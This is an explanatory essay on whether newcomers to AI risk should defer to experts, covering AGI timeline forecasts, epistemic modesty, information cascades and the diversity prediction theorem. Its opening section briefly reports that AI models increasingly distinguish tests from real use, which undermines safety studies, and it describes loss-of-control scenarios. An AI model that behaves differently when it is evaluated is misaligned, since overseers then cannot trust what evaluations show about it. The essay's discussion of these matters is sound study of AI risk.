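# Individual accuracy and collective diversity: whether newcomers to AI risk should defer to experts

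## What newcomers to AI risk defer about

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will cause serious harm. The term also refers to the field of people who study that possibility and try to reduce it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI systems into malicious use (such as fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons), malfunctions, and broader effects on society (such as job losses). Its malfunctions category includes "loss of control" scenarios, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.

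Loss of control is especially hard to learn about from experience. A doctor who misjudges an infection usually finds out within days. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% gets no such feedback, because the event can happen at most once and ten years without it are compatible with almost any estimate. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence as uneven. Researchers now have solid data on harms from AI-generated media or weaknesses in software, but for risks from future capabilities they rely on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. AI models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, which is a problem for the laboratory studies. Experts' views on the likelihood of loss of control vary widely, according to the summary in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

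Newcomers, meaning people in roughly their first years of studying or working on AI risk, have to choose what to believe and do long before anyone learns which experts were right. Most defer to others on at least some of these choices.

### Estimates, research priorities and careers

Newcomers can most easily adopt factual estimates from experts, such as the probability of a catastrophe or the date when very capable AI will arrive. People in the field call an estimate of that date a "timeline", and they often ask one another for theirs. Timelines usually predict the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

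*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May that year, defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events, gave 2047. Multiplying the experts' two medians gives only about a 40% chance by 2050, so a newcomer who repeats "the experts say 2050" leaves out an important condition.

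Other sources give much earlier dates. As of February 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave AGI, under yet another definition, an average 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and 50% by 2033 (80,000 Hours, *Shrinking AGI timelines*). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Less than two weeks later, Tadepalli (2026) replied in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that their main new evidence, an estimate of how fast the AI company Anthropic is progressing, concerns the automation of AI research and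 leaves open whether AI would then master everything else.

Borrowing a judgment about which research is worth doing is different, because there is no date by which the judgment will turn out true or false. For example, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes tests of AI systems, assessment of loss-of-control risk, secure facilities for running evaluations, and methods for specifying what a system should do and then verifying that it does so. A newcomer can use such a list as a reading plan. But a ranking of research depends on estimates of how soon the danger will come, what form it will take, and how many people already work on each problem. Someone who borrows the ranking also borrows those estimates, usually without noticing.

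Newcomers may also defer about what to work on, but the adviser may know far more about AI than they do and far less about their circumstances. An expert can give a predicted date in one sentence, but good career advice depends on the newcomer's skills, money, family and tolerance for failure, and may require more detail than the expert has time to give. Newcomers who follow the advice they imagine a famous researcher would give, based on an article, have exchanged no information with that researcher.

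A newcomer can defer to experts on one question and not on another. For example, they might accept the experts' AI timelines but choose an unfashionable project, or hold an unusual view of timelines but take a conventional job.

### One newcomer, asked for a timeline

Suppose Leila, six months into the field, goes to a workshop and someone asks for her timeline. She has read the main arguments and followed the trends in computing power, and on that basis alone she would say 2045. This is her *independent impression*. The entry *Independent impression* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to find the most effective ways to do good, defines it as a belief formed in a way that "excludes epistemic deference to the beliefs of others". Leila can still use other people's arguments, but she doesn't count the fact that they hold their views as evidence.

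She also knows that forecasters on Metaculus say 2033, and that people who have spent years on the question say earlier still. She gives these views some weight and moves her estimate to 2036. This is her *overall view*, what she believes after taking other people's opinions into account. According to *Independent impression*, Gregory Lewis made the same distinction between "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered" in a post about how modest people should be about their own beliefs. A credence is a degree of belief.

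*Deference* is adopting another person's view because that person holds it, rather than because one has checked the reasons. Leila's move from 2045 to 2036 is partial deference. If she had moved all the way to 2033, it would have been complete. Some philosophers use the word only for complete deference, in which one adopts the expert's exact probability. If Leila were 95% sure that AGI will arrive by 2060 and an expert were 80% sure, deferring in this sense would lower her confidence even though they both expect it.

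Her answer at the workshop matters to the people listening. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, suspected that few people who quote a timeline have worked one out, and that people were treating each other's numbers as independent evidence when they all came from perhaps ten people. The community would then think the question was nearly settled because its members kept repeating the same few estimates. Clarke recommended that people who have not formed a view name the person they rely on or admit that they don't know whom to trust, and launched a survey to find out whom people rely on. Leila could follow this advice by giving both numbers: "2045 on my own reading, 2036 once I count the forecasters."

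A newcomer who defers to experts still has to use her own judgment. Depending on the source she picks, she could come away with 2027, 2033 or 2050, and these dates don't all refer to the same event. If picking a forecaster at random and planning her career around the answer seems absurd to her, that is because she thinks some forecasters deserve more trust than others, and she has to work out for herself which ones.

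### Knowledge, authority and argument

People also go along with a view because of a role they have accepted. Suppose Leila takes a job and her manager asks her to plan on the assumption that AGI will arrive by 2030. She complies, as a painter would follow a client's choice of wall colour. This is deferring to authority, and large projects could hardly run without it, since a hundred people will never agree on every design choice. Leila has to act on the assumption at work, but her manager's request gives her no reason to believe it.

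The two kinds of deference are easy to confuse because a manager often does know more. After a year of writing plans around 2030, Leila may come to believe the date, though nobody gave her reasons to. She can guard against this by telling her manager when she is following an instruction that looks wrong to her. The dispute over newcomers and experts is about the other kind, *epistemic* deference, which means deferring to people because they know better.

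Being persuaded by an expert's argument is something else again. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, imagined a listener, Arthur, who hears two surprising claims about rocks. Barry, a famous geologist, makes one of them, and Charles, a teenage delinquent, makes the other. Neither gives a reason. Arthur puts 90% on the first claim and 10% on the second, and all he has to go on is who is speaking. In a second scenario two people make surprising claims about physics, one with a detailed explanation and references, the other with an argument full of leaps. Now Arthur can judge the reasoning. Yudkowsky's conclusion was that authority matters because experts tend to have good arguments, so a listener who knows the argument fully has little more to learn from the speaker's reputation. In the notation of probability:

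P(claim is true | argument, authority) ≈ P(claim is true | argument)

The difficulty for a newcomer is the word "fully". Leila can follow each step of an argument about computing power and still not know whether a specialist would spot a missing consideration in the third step. In the comments on Clarke's post, Clarke said that accepting an argument one finds convincing is not deference. One commenter replied that this distinction is much easier to draw in theory than in practice. A person who hears "AI is so many years away, for these technical reasons" may feel persuaded by the reasons when they were mostly persuaded by the speaker's standing. A speaker who believes the conclusion may also never mention the counterarguments. So some of what newcomers report as independent impressions will be deference that they haven't noticed.

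### Accuracy for one person and for a field

*Individual accuracy* is how close one person's belief is to the truth, on average. *Collective accuracy* is how close a group's combined judgment is to the truth, whether the group reaches it by averaging, voting or arguing. The two can differ a great deal. Suppose AGI will arrive in 2040. If one forecaster says 2030 and another says 2050, each is off by ten years, but their average is right. If both say 2048, each is off by only eight years, but their average is also off by eight.

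In the second case the pair lacks *diversity*, which is how much the members' judgments, or the approaches they pursue, differ. The members also have *correlated error*, which means they are wrong in the same direction, so averaging their judgments does not cancel the mistake. Standard formulas give the resulting loss of accuracy.

Predictions about what AI will be able to do by a certain date get checked, unlike predictions of catastrophe. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared earlier forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had expected much slower progress than occurred. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, as did Todd. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median guess was that AI would solve an open mathematical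 problem of the rank of a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of those prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Asking another thousand researchers would not have helped, because the typical researcher's guess was decades too late.

That episode does not prove that anyone copied anyone else. Todd explains his own misses by saying that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether a recent speed-up would last, and forecasters can independently misread the same ambiguous trend. Less deference would not prevent such errors. People can also share an assumption while giving different dates. Tadepalli thinks the AI safety community has adopted the assumption, from Lifland and colleagues' model, that the step from superhuman AI research to superhuman work of every kind is just one more milestone in AI research.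 If that is wrong, many people will again be wrong together, this time by expecting too much too soon.

The case for worrying about deference can be set out in four steps:

1. A newcomer who defers to well-chosen experts will usually hold more accurate beliefs than one who relies on an independent impression.
2. When many newcomers defer to the same experts, their errors become more alike.
3. How well the field performs depends on how alike its members' errors are, as well as on how accurate each member is.
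4. Therefore the habit that is best for each member's accuracy may be worse for the field.

The conclusion includes "may" because the premises don't specify how much accuracy each newcomer gains or how much diversity the field loses. If deference makes each newcomer far more accurate and reduces the field's diversity only a little, the field gains as well. The third premise also depends on newcomers' opinions affecting the field's results. If Leila copies a date but never mentions it or acts on it, she harms nobody else, but she can mislead other people by repeating it at workshops and leave a line of work with nobody pursuing it by using the date to choose her research.

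People have taken four positions on the conflict. Some hold that newcomers should mostly defer, because people who know more are more often right and the harm to the field is small or avoidable. Others want newcomers to form their own views and act on them, because if everyone in a field makes the same mistake, nobody is left to notice it. A third group thinks newcomers can believe the experts and still reason, speak and do research from an independent impression. *Six Roles for Inclination*, a philosophy paper, presents a similar idea about people who think the experts are probably right while their own reasoning still seems sound to them. A fourth group would divide the work, so that some people explore unpopular possibilities while the rest follow the best current judgment.

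## The case for deferring to people who know more

The argument that newcomers should mostly defer starts from everyday cases. In *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Lewis (2017) imagines a mother who plans to bet against Google's shares because she is sure they will crash. Her family could argue with her about Google, or they could point out that she would be betting against hedge funds that have better information and years of experience, and ask whether she expects to beat them. The second approach depends on how often people in her position turn out to be right, not on Google's prospects.

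Lewis calls this way of forming beliefs *epistemic modesty*. Almost everyone accepts a little of it. For example, a man who sees all his neighbours' bins out on Tuesday will doubt his belief that collection is on Thursday. Lewis defends a much stronger version, in which a person's own conviction should count for no more than that of one other equally reliable person, and for almost nothing where real experts exist. In practice this means finding the group most likely to know the answer, believing what its members agree on, and having little confidence in any answer if they disagree.

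### What an outsider would believe

Lewis's main argument concerns Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees and disagree about whether one of them is an oak. After they have shared all their reasons, Adam still puts the probability at 0.8 and Beatrice at 0.4. Oliver knows nothing about trees, but he hears both numbers and knows that the two people are equally reliable, so his best guess is 0.6. If they disagreed in the same way about ten thousand trees, Oliver would do better by averaging their numbers every time than by leaning towards either person. Lewis thinks Adam should say 0.6 too, because the fact that one of the opinions is his own has no bearing on whether the tree is an oak.

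If Adam moved back from 0.6 towards 0.8 because he has looked at the leaves and Oliver hasn't, he would be counting the leaves twice, since he already took them into account when he arrived at 0.8. When one person knows far more than the other, the compromise should be closer to that person's estimate. Lewis compares the novice to a sundial and the expert to an atomic clock, because someone who has read the clock learns practically nothing more from the sundial.

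Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, also reasons from measuring devices. If one device gives the right answer 80% of the time and another 60%, nobody who could use only one would choose the worse one. Huemer sees no reason to make an exception when the worse device is one's own mind. Someone who thinks through a question on which the experts agree gains nothing if she reaches their answer, and is probably wrong if she reaches a different one. If she reaches no answer, she has probably missed a truth she could have learned simply by accepting theirs.

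A newcomer can use both devices. If the devices' errors are independent and the two possible answers were equally likely at the start, agreement raises the probability that the better device is right from 80% to about 86%. Disagreement lowers it to about 73%, so she still picks the better device's answer, and the worse device affects only her confidence.

Huemer poses a puzzle for teachers who tell students to think for themselves. A student who has passed a course in critical thinking studies a hard question in ethics and brings a professor the answer. Few professors would adopt it on the student's word. Huemer asks why the student should trust the answer if the method is too unreliable for the professor to trust it.

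The advice changes when experts disagree. If they can't settle a question with all their advantages, a beginner is unlikely to, so Huemer recommends suspending judgment. Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, counts even this as a form of deference to the divided experts. This advice is hard to follow on AI risk, because experts disagree widely about the probability of losing control of AI, and a newcomer who has to choose a job can't suspend judgment about everything that bears on the choice. Lewis's version is more useful to her because it lets her give some probability to each of the main expert views and compare her options under all of them.

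### Trusting oneself and trusting others

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that people who trust only themselves are inconsistent, whether or not they are often wrong. Nobody can check that their memory and reasoning work without using memory and reasoning, so everyone has to begin by trusting faculties they can't independently verify. According to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the argument continues that a rational person treats like cases alike, and other people's faculties are much like one's own, so a rational person must extend the same basic trust to them. *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth* (Zagzebski, 2013) concludes that epistemic egoism, the refusal to extend this trust, is as indefensible as ethical egoism.

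This gives Leila, the newcomer who would say 2045 on her own reading, a reason to believe what anyone else believes, though other evidence can easily outweigh it. The reason applies equally to her neighbour who thinks AI is a fad, so it doesn't yet favour experts. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, therefore adds a condition. If Leila conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what an expert believes than by working it out herself, the expert's belief should replace her own reasons, not just be added to them. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén has answered that experts, at least, should not defer to one another this way, because their agreement is stronger evidence for everyone else if each has judged alone.

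Zagzebski's consistency argument supports trusting other people, but it doesn't settle whether an expert's opinion should replace Leila's or only outweigh it. That depends on how accurate each of them is and on how much their errors overlap.

### How much weight to give one's own estimate

Suppose Leila and an expert each estimate the year in which AGI will arrive, and neither leans systematically early or late. The expert's typical error (the standard deviation, in statistical terms) is E, and Leila's is N. Their errors have a correlation of r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. Leila blends the two estimates, giving weight w to her own and 1 − w to the expert's. The average squared error of the blend, its error variance, is:

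V = w²N² + (1 − w)²E² + 2w(1 − w)rEN

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that makes the error smallest:

w = (E² − rEN) / (E² + N² − 2rEN)

If the two are equally accurate, w is one half whenever r is below 1, which is the answer Lewis gives for Adam and Beatrice. If the expert's typical error is 1 and Leila's is 2, their error variances are 1 and 4. When their errors are unrelated, the best weight on her own estimate is 0.2, which gives an error variance of 0.8. Copying the expert therefore reduces Leila's variance from 4 to 1, and blending the two estimates with the best weight reduces it only a little further, to 0.8.

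Even that small gain disappears if their errors are correlated enough. At r = 0.5, the top of the fraction is 1 − 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 0, so she should give her own estimate no weight. A correlation of 0.5 is easy to imagine for a newcomer like Leila, who learned about timelines by reading what experts wrote. If they all missed something, she probably missed it too.

The formula also helps answer an objection that Huemer considers, that people should weigh the experts' views together with their own. Huemer replies that the possible gain is tiny and that people tend to overrate their own impressions. If Leila's errors are unrelated to the expert's, giving her own estimate a weight above 0.4 makes her less accurate than if she simply copied the expert. Weighting the two estimates equally gives a variance of 1.25. If she can average ten equally good experts whose errors are independent, the best weight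 on her own estimate drops to about 2%.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured E, N or r for predictions of AGI. The assumption that nobody leans early or late is also doubtful. When most of a field errs in the same direction, as AI researchers did about mathematics, an outsider who errs in the other direction is worth more than her typical error suggests. But she would have to know which way the field is leaning.

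### Whether people in the field defer too little

Some effective altruists think their community defers too little. One argues that anyone considering an action should give other people's beliefs about its effects as much weight as their own. On this view, most people favour their own beliefs, and effective altruists have only partly corrected for this. By this reasoning, people who criticise a long-standing practice on the community's forum should first ask whether its defenders have already spent years considering the objection.

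When another member asked for examples, this person replied that none could demonstrate the point, because people who disagree about which projects are best will also disagree about who should have deferred. A critic did name organisations that had gone ahead against the advice of more experienced people and, in the critic's opinion, done enormous good. One was the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted its founder of fraud a year later.

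Expecting newcomers to form independent views can also do harm. A researcher who studies the internal workings of AI models recalled hearing, on entering the field, that newcomers must think for themselves about AI safety. This made the researcher so anxious that they felt paralysed and almost gave up. The researcher later listed four reasons for forming one's own view: believing true things, helping the community notice what it has missed, staying motivated, and doing better research. They found the first unconvincing, because it isn't hard to find several people who are smarter and have thought about a problem for longer, and to average their views. They ranked motivation first, research quality and impact tied for second, and the benefit to the community last by a wide margin, and would give that last reason no more than 5% of their effort.

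If that ranking is right, most of the value of independent thought lies in drive and research skill, and a newcomer can build both while believing the experts. But the ranking measures only how much a person's effort helps their own work. A field that would suffer badly without any independent thinkers may still gain little from one more, just as one more vaccination does little in a town where everyone else is vaccinated.

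Matheson describes a disadvantage of copying for the newcomer herself. Bill believes that butter is healthier than margarine because a reliable source told him so. He then learns that some nutrition studies were badly flawed. Since he doesn't know whether his source relied on them, he can't tell whether to change his mind. Leila has the same problem if she borrows a date of 2033 without the reasons and then reads that a new AI model has disappointed its makers. Matheson's remedy is to keep the expert's answer but also study the reasons for it.

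### Choosing whom to trust

A newcomer who wants to defer must first choose whom to defer to, which Lewis admits can be hard. Suppose a person in the early 1940s wanted to know whether anyone would soon build a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones. Specialists in explosives would probably have said no, and physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. The physicists were the right people to ask, but recognizing that takes some understanding of the problem. For AGI timelines, a newcomer could ask AI researchers, economists or professional forecasters, none of whom is obviously the right group. AI researchers, for example, succeed by building things and publishing papers, which doesn't guarantee that they can predict when AGI will arrive.

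One writer on AI risk has proposed four grounds for deferring to somebody:

- a good record on the exact subject in question;
- membership of a profession that selects strongly for being right about it, as mathematics does because others can check a proof;
- a habit of making arguments that hold up when one examines them;
- much greater intelligence combined with honesty.

The writer adds that the last of these can fail, since many of the smartest people a few centuries ago were superstitious. On these grounds, the writer would give superforecasters' views on AI almost no weight, partly because they have a poor record of predicting AI progress.

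Leila can look up a forecasting record without being an expert herself. Judging arguments is harder, and if she trusts whoever seems to argue well, she may just pick people who share her assumptions. A commenter called the writer's case against superforecasters somewhat circular for this reason. The writer denied this but conceded that the case used the writer's own views to dismiss the superforecasters' views, and maintained that correct arguments are a good reason to trust someone. Lewis would also ask Leila, "How are you better?" If superforecasters turn out to be bad at predicting AI, she has reason to look for better experts, but no reason yet to think that six months of reading have made her one.

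In *Ingroup Deference*, the economist Philip Trammell suggests looking at how people came to their beliefs. In his example, half of a population starts out giving some event a probability of 1/3 and the other half starts at 1/2. Everyone knows that one person has researched the question. Her research had a 1/10 chance of justifying an increase of 1/6, a 1/10 chance of justifying an equal decrease, and an 8/10 chance of turning up nothing useful. She now says 1/2. She could have started at 1/3 and found evidence for an increase, or started at 1/2 and found nothing, and the second is eight times as likely. A stranger should therefore raise his own probability by only a ninth of 1/6, or less than two percentage points.

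A friend who knows that Ana used to be a sceptic can add the whole 1/6 and go from 1/3 to 1/2. A friend who knows that she was always an enthusiast shouldn't change their estimate. Neither friend has to decide whether the sceptics or the enthusiasts had the more sensible starting point, because they update only on what Ana learned.

Trammell applies this to effective altruists' unusual beliefs about AI. Many of those who expect AI to cause explosive economic growth began with ordinary expectations and changed their minds after a lot of research, so Trammell gives their view significantly more weight than outsiders' views. Trammell gives effective altruists only slightly more weight than outsiders on the risk of an AI catastrophe, because many of them were worried before much research existed, and people who found the worry far-fetched tended to leave the community. A newcomer can use the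 same test by asking experts what they thought before they studied the subject and what changed their minds.

A newcomer should also not dismiss sceptics for not having read the arguments. Yudkowsky has warned about AI for decades, and Mark Zuckerberg has heard of the warnings and remains unconvinced. Trammell points out that the more expert one thinks Yudkowsky is, the more his testimony's failure to persuade Zuckerberg counts as evidence.

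### When splitting the difference goes wrong

Lewis recommends averaging even if Adam and Beatrice can share only their probabilities, not their reasons. This advice can fail badly when they have seen different evidence. Suppose both start with odds of 1 to 6 that a claim is true, a probability of about 14%. Adam then finds evidence that moves him to 2 to 1, and Beatrice finds independent evidence that moves her to 1 to 2. Averaging their probabilities, 67% and 33%, gives 50%.

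But Adam's evidence multiplied the odds by 12, and Beatrice's multiplied them by 3. Someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply the starting odds of 1/6 by 12 and by 3 to get 6 to 1, or about 86%. So hearing from Beatrice should make Adam *more* confident, even though her number is lower than his. The calculation works only if they started from the same odds, drew the right conclusions and saw independent evidence. If they had both read the same article, multiplying would count it twice. So before Leila averages two forecasts, she should find out what each forecaster knows that the other doesn't. Adam still has reason to listen to Beatrice, whose opinion affects his forecast more here than it would under Lewis's rule.

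A commenter on *Ingroup Deference* raised another problem with acting on blended beliefs. Say you think your plan has a 90% chance of working and would then earn $1,000, while experts think it has a 10% chance and would earn $100. Averaging the chances gives 50% and averaging the payoffs gives $550, so the plan looks worth $275. But it is worth $900 on your view and $10 on the experts' view, which average to $455. The commenter concluded that people should rarely use deferential probabilities to make decisions. Trammell replied that success and payoff often go together, and that ordinary probabilities can handle this. Trammell is right about this example, because giving each complete view a 50% chance of being right also yields $455. The error came from averaging chances and payoffs separately, and a newcomer can avoid it by keeping each expert's estimates together.

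### When the experts are predictably wrong

Yudkowsky attacked modesty in the book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). An inadequate equilibrium is a situation in which a system works badly but nobody inside it gains by fixing it. A central banker, for example, may lose little personally by keeping a harmful policy. Yudkowsky argued that a careful outsider can sometimes see a mistake in such a system that the professionals have no incentive to correct. He also argued, in Trammell's summary, that a modest person would have to take seriously the existence of God, because so many people believe in it, and the possibility of being as deluded as a psychiatric patient. Yudkowsky's alternative is to track how reliable people have been, including oneself, and trust them accordingly.

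Trammell gives both possibilities some probability and finds neither absurd. Trammell also thinks it is sensible to keep track of who is reliable, but the other side in a dispute may have done the same and reached the opposite conclusion about whom to trust.

Lewis agrees that experts sometimes fail for predictable reasons but doubts that outsiders can exploit this. For example, most public health specialists know a lot about smoking but much less about nicotine on its own. Somebody in a neighbouring field does know about nicotine, though, and an amateur would need to do a great deal of work to catch up. Lewis likens the best-known contrarians to venture capitalists. Their bold guesses are right more often than chance would predict but still usually wrong, so it makes sense to investigate the guesses without believing them.

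The dispute therefore depends on whether people can tell in advance where the experts have gone wrong. The book's examples are weak evidence that they can. One is a criticism of the Bank of Japan's monetary policy that recognised economists had already made. Another is a home-made light treatment for one person's winter depression. AI itself is a better example, since Trammell grants that effective altruists were arguably ahead of most people on its progress, as they were on Covid-19. But a newcomer who now trusts them because of that success is still deferring to people with a good record.

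Philosophers also object that modesty is self-defeating. Most philosophers who study disagreement reject the strong version, so a modest person should reject it too. Lewis replies that the rule doesn't apply to itself, but admits that this exception is inelegant. Huemer replies that the argument is aimed at professional philosophers, who would have to assess it on its merits before lay people could defer to them about it. Neither answer is fully satisfying, but the objection doesn't show that Leila's date for AGI would be more accurate if she ignored the forecasters.

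Lewis takes the effects on other people more seriously. If everyone relied on the consensus, nobody would find new evidence or discover that the experts were wrong. Modesty can also distort the consensus. Suppose Beatrice hears Adam's estimate of 0.8 and moves hers from 0.4 to 0.6. Charlie, whose own estimate is 0.4, then averages the three numbers and gets 0.6. The average of their original estimates is only 0.53. Charlie's result is higher because Beatrice's new estimate already includes Adam's, so Charlie has unknowingly counted Adam one and a half times.

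## The case for independent judgment: errors that a group shares

Charlie counted Adam's opinion too heavily because he couldn't see what Beatrice had thought before she heard from Adam. The problem gets worse as the line of people grows. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 diners who arrive one at a time and choose between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Each diner has a private tip about which is better. Before considering their tips, they all know that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. The tips are equally reliable, and 99 of the 100 favour B.

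The one diner whose tip favours A happens to arrive first and chooses A. The second diner infers the first one's tip, which cancels her own, so she goes by the initial 51% chance that A is better and also chooses A. She would have done so whatever her tip was, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. All 100 people eat at A, although their combined tips make it practically certain that B is better.

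None of them has reasoned badly. But if the second diner had followed her own tip, the third would have known about it and picked B, as would everyone behind him. By ignoring it, she harms the people behind her, and Banerjee calls this kind of harm to others a "herd externality". On this account, a society may do better if it makes some people use only their own information. Banerjee suspects that the same herding happens when academics choose a research topic because it is "hot".

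### How often a crowd copies a mistake

An *information cascade* begins when a person does best by copying the people who chose before her, whatever her own evidence suggests. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) calculated how often such cascades go wrong.

Suppose a new research programme has a 50% chance of being promising, and newcomers decide one after another whether it is. Each studies it privately and reaches the right answer 70% of the time. They see what earlier newcomers decided, but not why.

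1. The first newcomer follows her own reading and is right 70% of the time.
2. The second follows his own reading if it agrees with her decision. If it doesn't, the two cancel out and he flips a coin.
3. If the first two made the same decision, the third copies them even when her own reading disagrees. The first person's decision cancels her reading, and the second person's decision tips the balance, because it is still weak evidence even though a coin may have produced it. A cascade has begun.
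4. If the first two made different decisions, the third is back in the first newcomer's position, and the process starts again.

Once a cascade has begun, everyone copies, and nobody's decision tells the next person anything. When each private reading is right with probability p, the chance that the cascade settles on the truth is:

p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

With p = 0.7 this is 1.19/1.58, or about 75%. The chance that ten people go by without starting a cascade is about 0.04%.

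Copying helps each person who does it. A newcomer who arrives late and copies is right 75% of the time, compared with 70% if she judges alone. But the majority of 101 newcomers is wrong about one time in four when they copy, and less than once in 10,000 times when they all judge alone and then vote.

A newcomer who understands what has happened should be only about 75% sure of the popular answer, no matter how many people have given it. If she treats a thousand copied decisions as a thousand independent opinions, she will be almost certain. Because a cascade rests on so little evidence, it is also fragile, which Bikhchandani and colleagues think explains why fashions change so abruptly. In this example, one contrary public result, as reliable as a single person's reading, would be enough to break the cascade, because the next newcomer whose own reading also disagreed would say so. A field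 that often gets public results can therefore recover quickly from a bad start, but research on loss of control gets few decisive results.

It also helps if people whose evidence is tied follow their own reading instead of flipping a coin. The cascade then settles on the truth about 84% of the time. The second newcomer loses nothing by following his own reading, since the two options look equally good to him.

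The model fits newcomers' career and project choices better than their forecasts. It assumes that people see others' decisions but not the evidence behind them. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if people could see the evidence, a long enough run of contrary findings would overturn a mistaken consensus. People who work on AI risk publish long arguments, so some of the evidence behind their views is visible. A forecast date also gives more information than a yes or no. A listener who knew that Leila gave the Metaculus forecasters three-quarters of the weight could work back from her 2036 to the 2045 she started with. A newcomer choosing a project, however, may know which projects her friends joined without knowing what they privately thought of the alternatives, and her own choice is only whether to join.

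### Independence as a favour to other people

The second diner could have saved the other 98 from a bad dinner, but only by choosing the restaurant she had reason to think was slightly worse. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, measured this kind of sacrifice with a standard urn puzzle. Two-thirds of the balls are black in one urn and white in the other. Somebody picks an urn at random, and ten people take turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back and publicly guessing which urn it came from.

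Rich and Liu simulated 400,000 rounds under two rules. When everyone used all the evidence available, the third person was right 74% of the time. When the third person ignored the earlier guesses and reported only the colour of her own ball, her accuracy fell to 67%. The fourth person's accuracy stayed the same, but the fifth to the tenth each gained two or three percentage points, for a total of 14, compared with the seven she lost.

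This has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated. If the ten people play many rounds in random order, they all gain from a rule that the third person reports her own ball, but each would gain even more by breaking the rule whenever she came third. Rich and Liu put a beneficiary's gain at three points, which is higher than the average of about 2.3 in their simulation, but the dilemma remains with the lower figure.

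People stick to their own evidence more often than selfish reasoning would justify. In one experiment that Rich and Liu discuss, 26% of guesses followed the ball the guesser had drawn even though the total evidence pointed the other way. In another, professional traders who could have started a cascade trusted their own signal 51% of the time, while students did so 39% of the time, yet the two groups earned similar amounts. Rich and Liu suggest that such people may be cooperating sensibly, as people do when they expect to meet again. They could also be overconfident, which would help the group just as much.

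The comparison explains why advice that is good for one newcomer to AI risk can be bad if a thousand newcomers follow it. It also suggests that people who think for themselves benefit everyone else without being rewarded for it, so a field that wants more of them may have to provide a reward.

### Why disagreement makes an average better

Cascades concern choices between a few options. When people give numbers, such as dates or probabilities, someone can average them, and the benefit of averaging follows from a piece of algebra. Let θ be the true value, x₁ to xₙ the individual estimates, and c their average. Then:

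(c − θ)² = average of (xᵢ − θ)² − average of (xᵢ − c)²

The left side is the crowd's squared error. The first term on the right is the average squared error of its members, and the second is the variance of their estimates, which measures how much they disagree. The identity follows from writing each person's error xᵢ − θ as (xᵢ − c) + (c − θ), squaring it, and averaging over everyone. The cross term disappears because the differences from the average, xᵢ − c, add up to zero.

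If AGI arrives in 2040, the two forecasters from earlier, who say 2030 and 2050, have an average squared error of 100. The variance of their forecasts is also 100, so the crowd's squared error is zero. If both instead say 2048, their average squared error falls to 64, but the variance falls to zero, so the crowd's squared error rises to 64.

Scott Page, of the University of Michigan, calls this identity the Diversity Prediction Theorem. In *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994), Krogh and Vedelsby derived it for groups of neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. They pointed out that a million identical networks provide no more information than one.

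Krogh and Vedelsby also tried to make a group more accurate by increasing disagreement. They trained five networks on 200 examples of a simple curve and held back a different set of examples from each. Having fewer examples should make each network less accurate on its own but make the five disagree more. When they held back 40 examples from each network, the group did about as well as when they held back none. In other set-ups it did better or worse. More disagreement improves a group's average only if the members don't lose too much accuracy, and how much is too much varies from case to case.

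The identity also implies that the members' average squared error is at least as large as the variance of their estimates, because the group's squared error can't be negative. If half the experts say 2030 and half say 2050, their average squared error is at least 100, whenever AGI arrives. Close agreement gives no such information, since people who agree may all be right or all be wrong. Krogh and Vedelsby used disagreement to choose new examples for their networks. The group learned significantly better with examples from wherever the networks disagreed most than with random ones. If a field's members copy one another, their remaining disagreements no longer show where the field's knowledge is weakest.

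Yudkowsky objects in *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* that the identity is a tautology, which would hold even if someone treated the brightness of fireflies as a forecast. It also depends on squaring the errors. Suppose AGI arrives in 2040, two forecasters say 2041 and 2049, and the penalty for an error is its square root. Their penalties are 1 and 3, which average 2. The penalty for their average forecast, 2045, is about 2.2, so averaging has made things worse. This can happen when everyone misses in the same direction and a large miss is not much worse than a small one. Some decisions about AI may be like that. If a safety measure has to be ready before AGI arrives, being two years late could be nearly as bad as being twenty years late.

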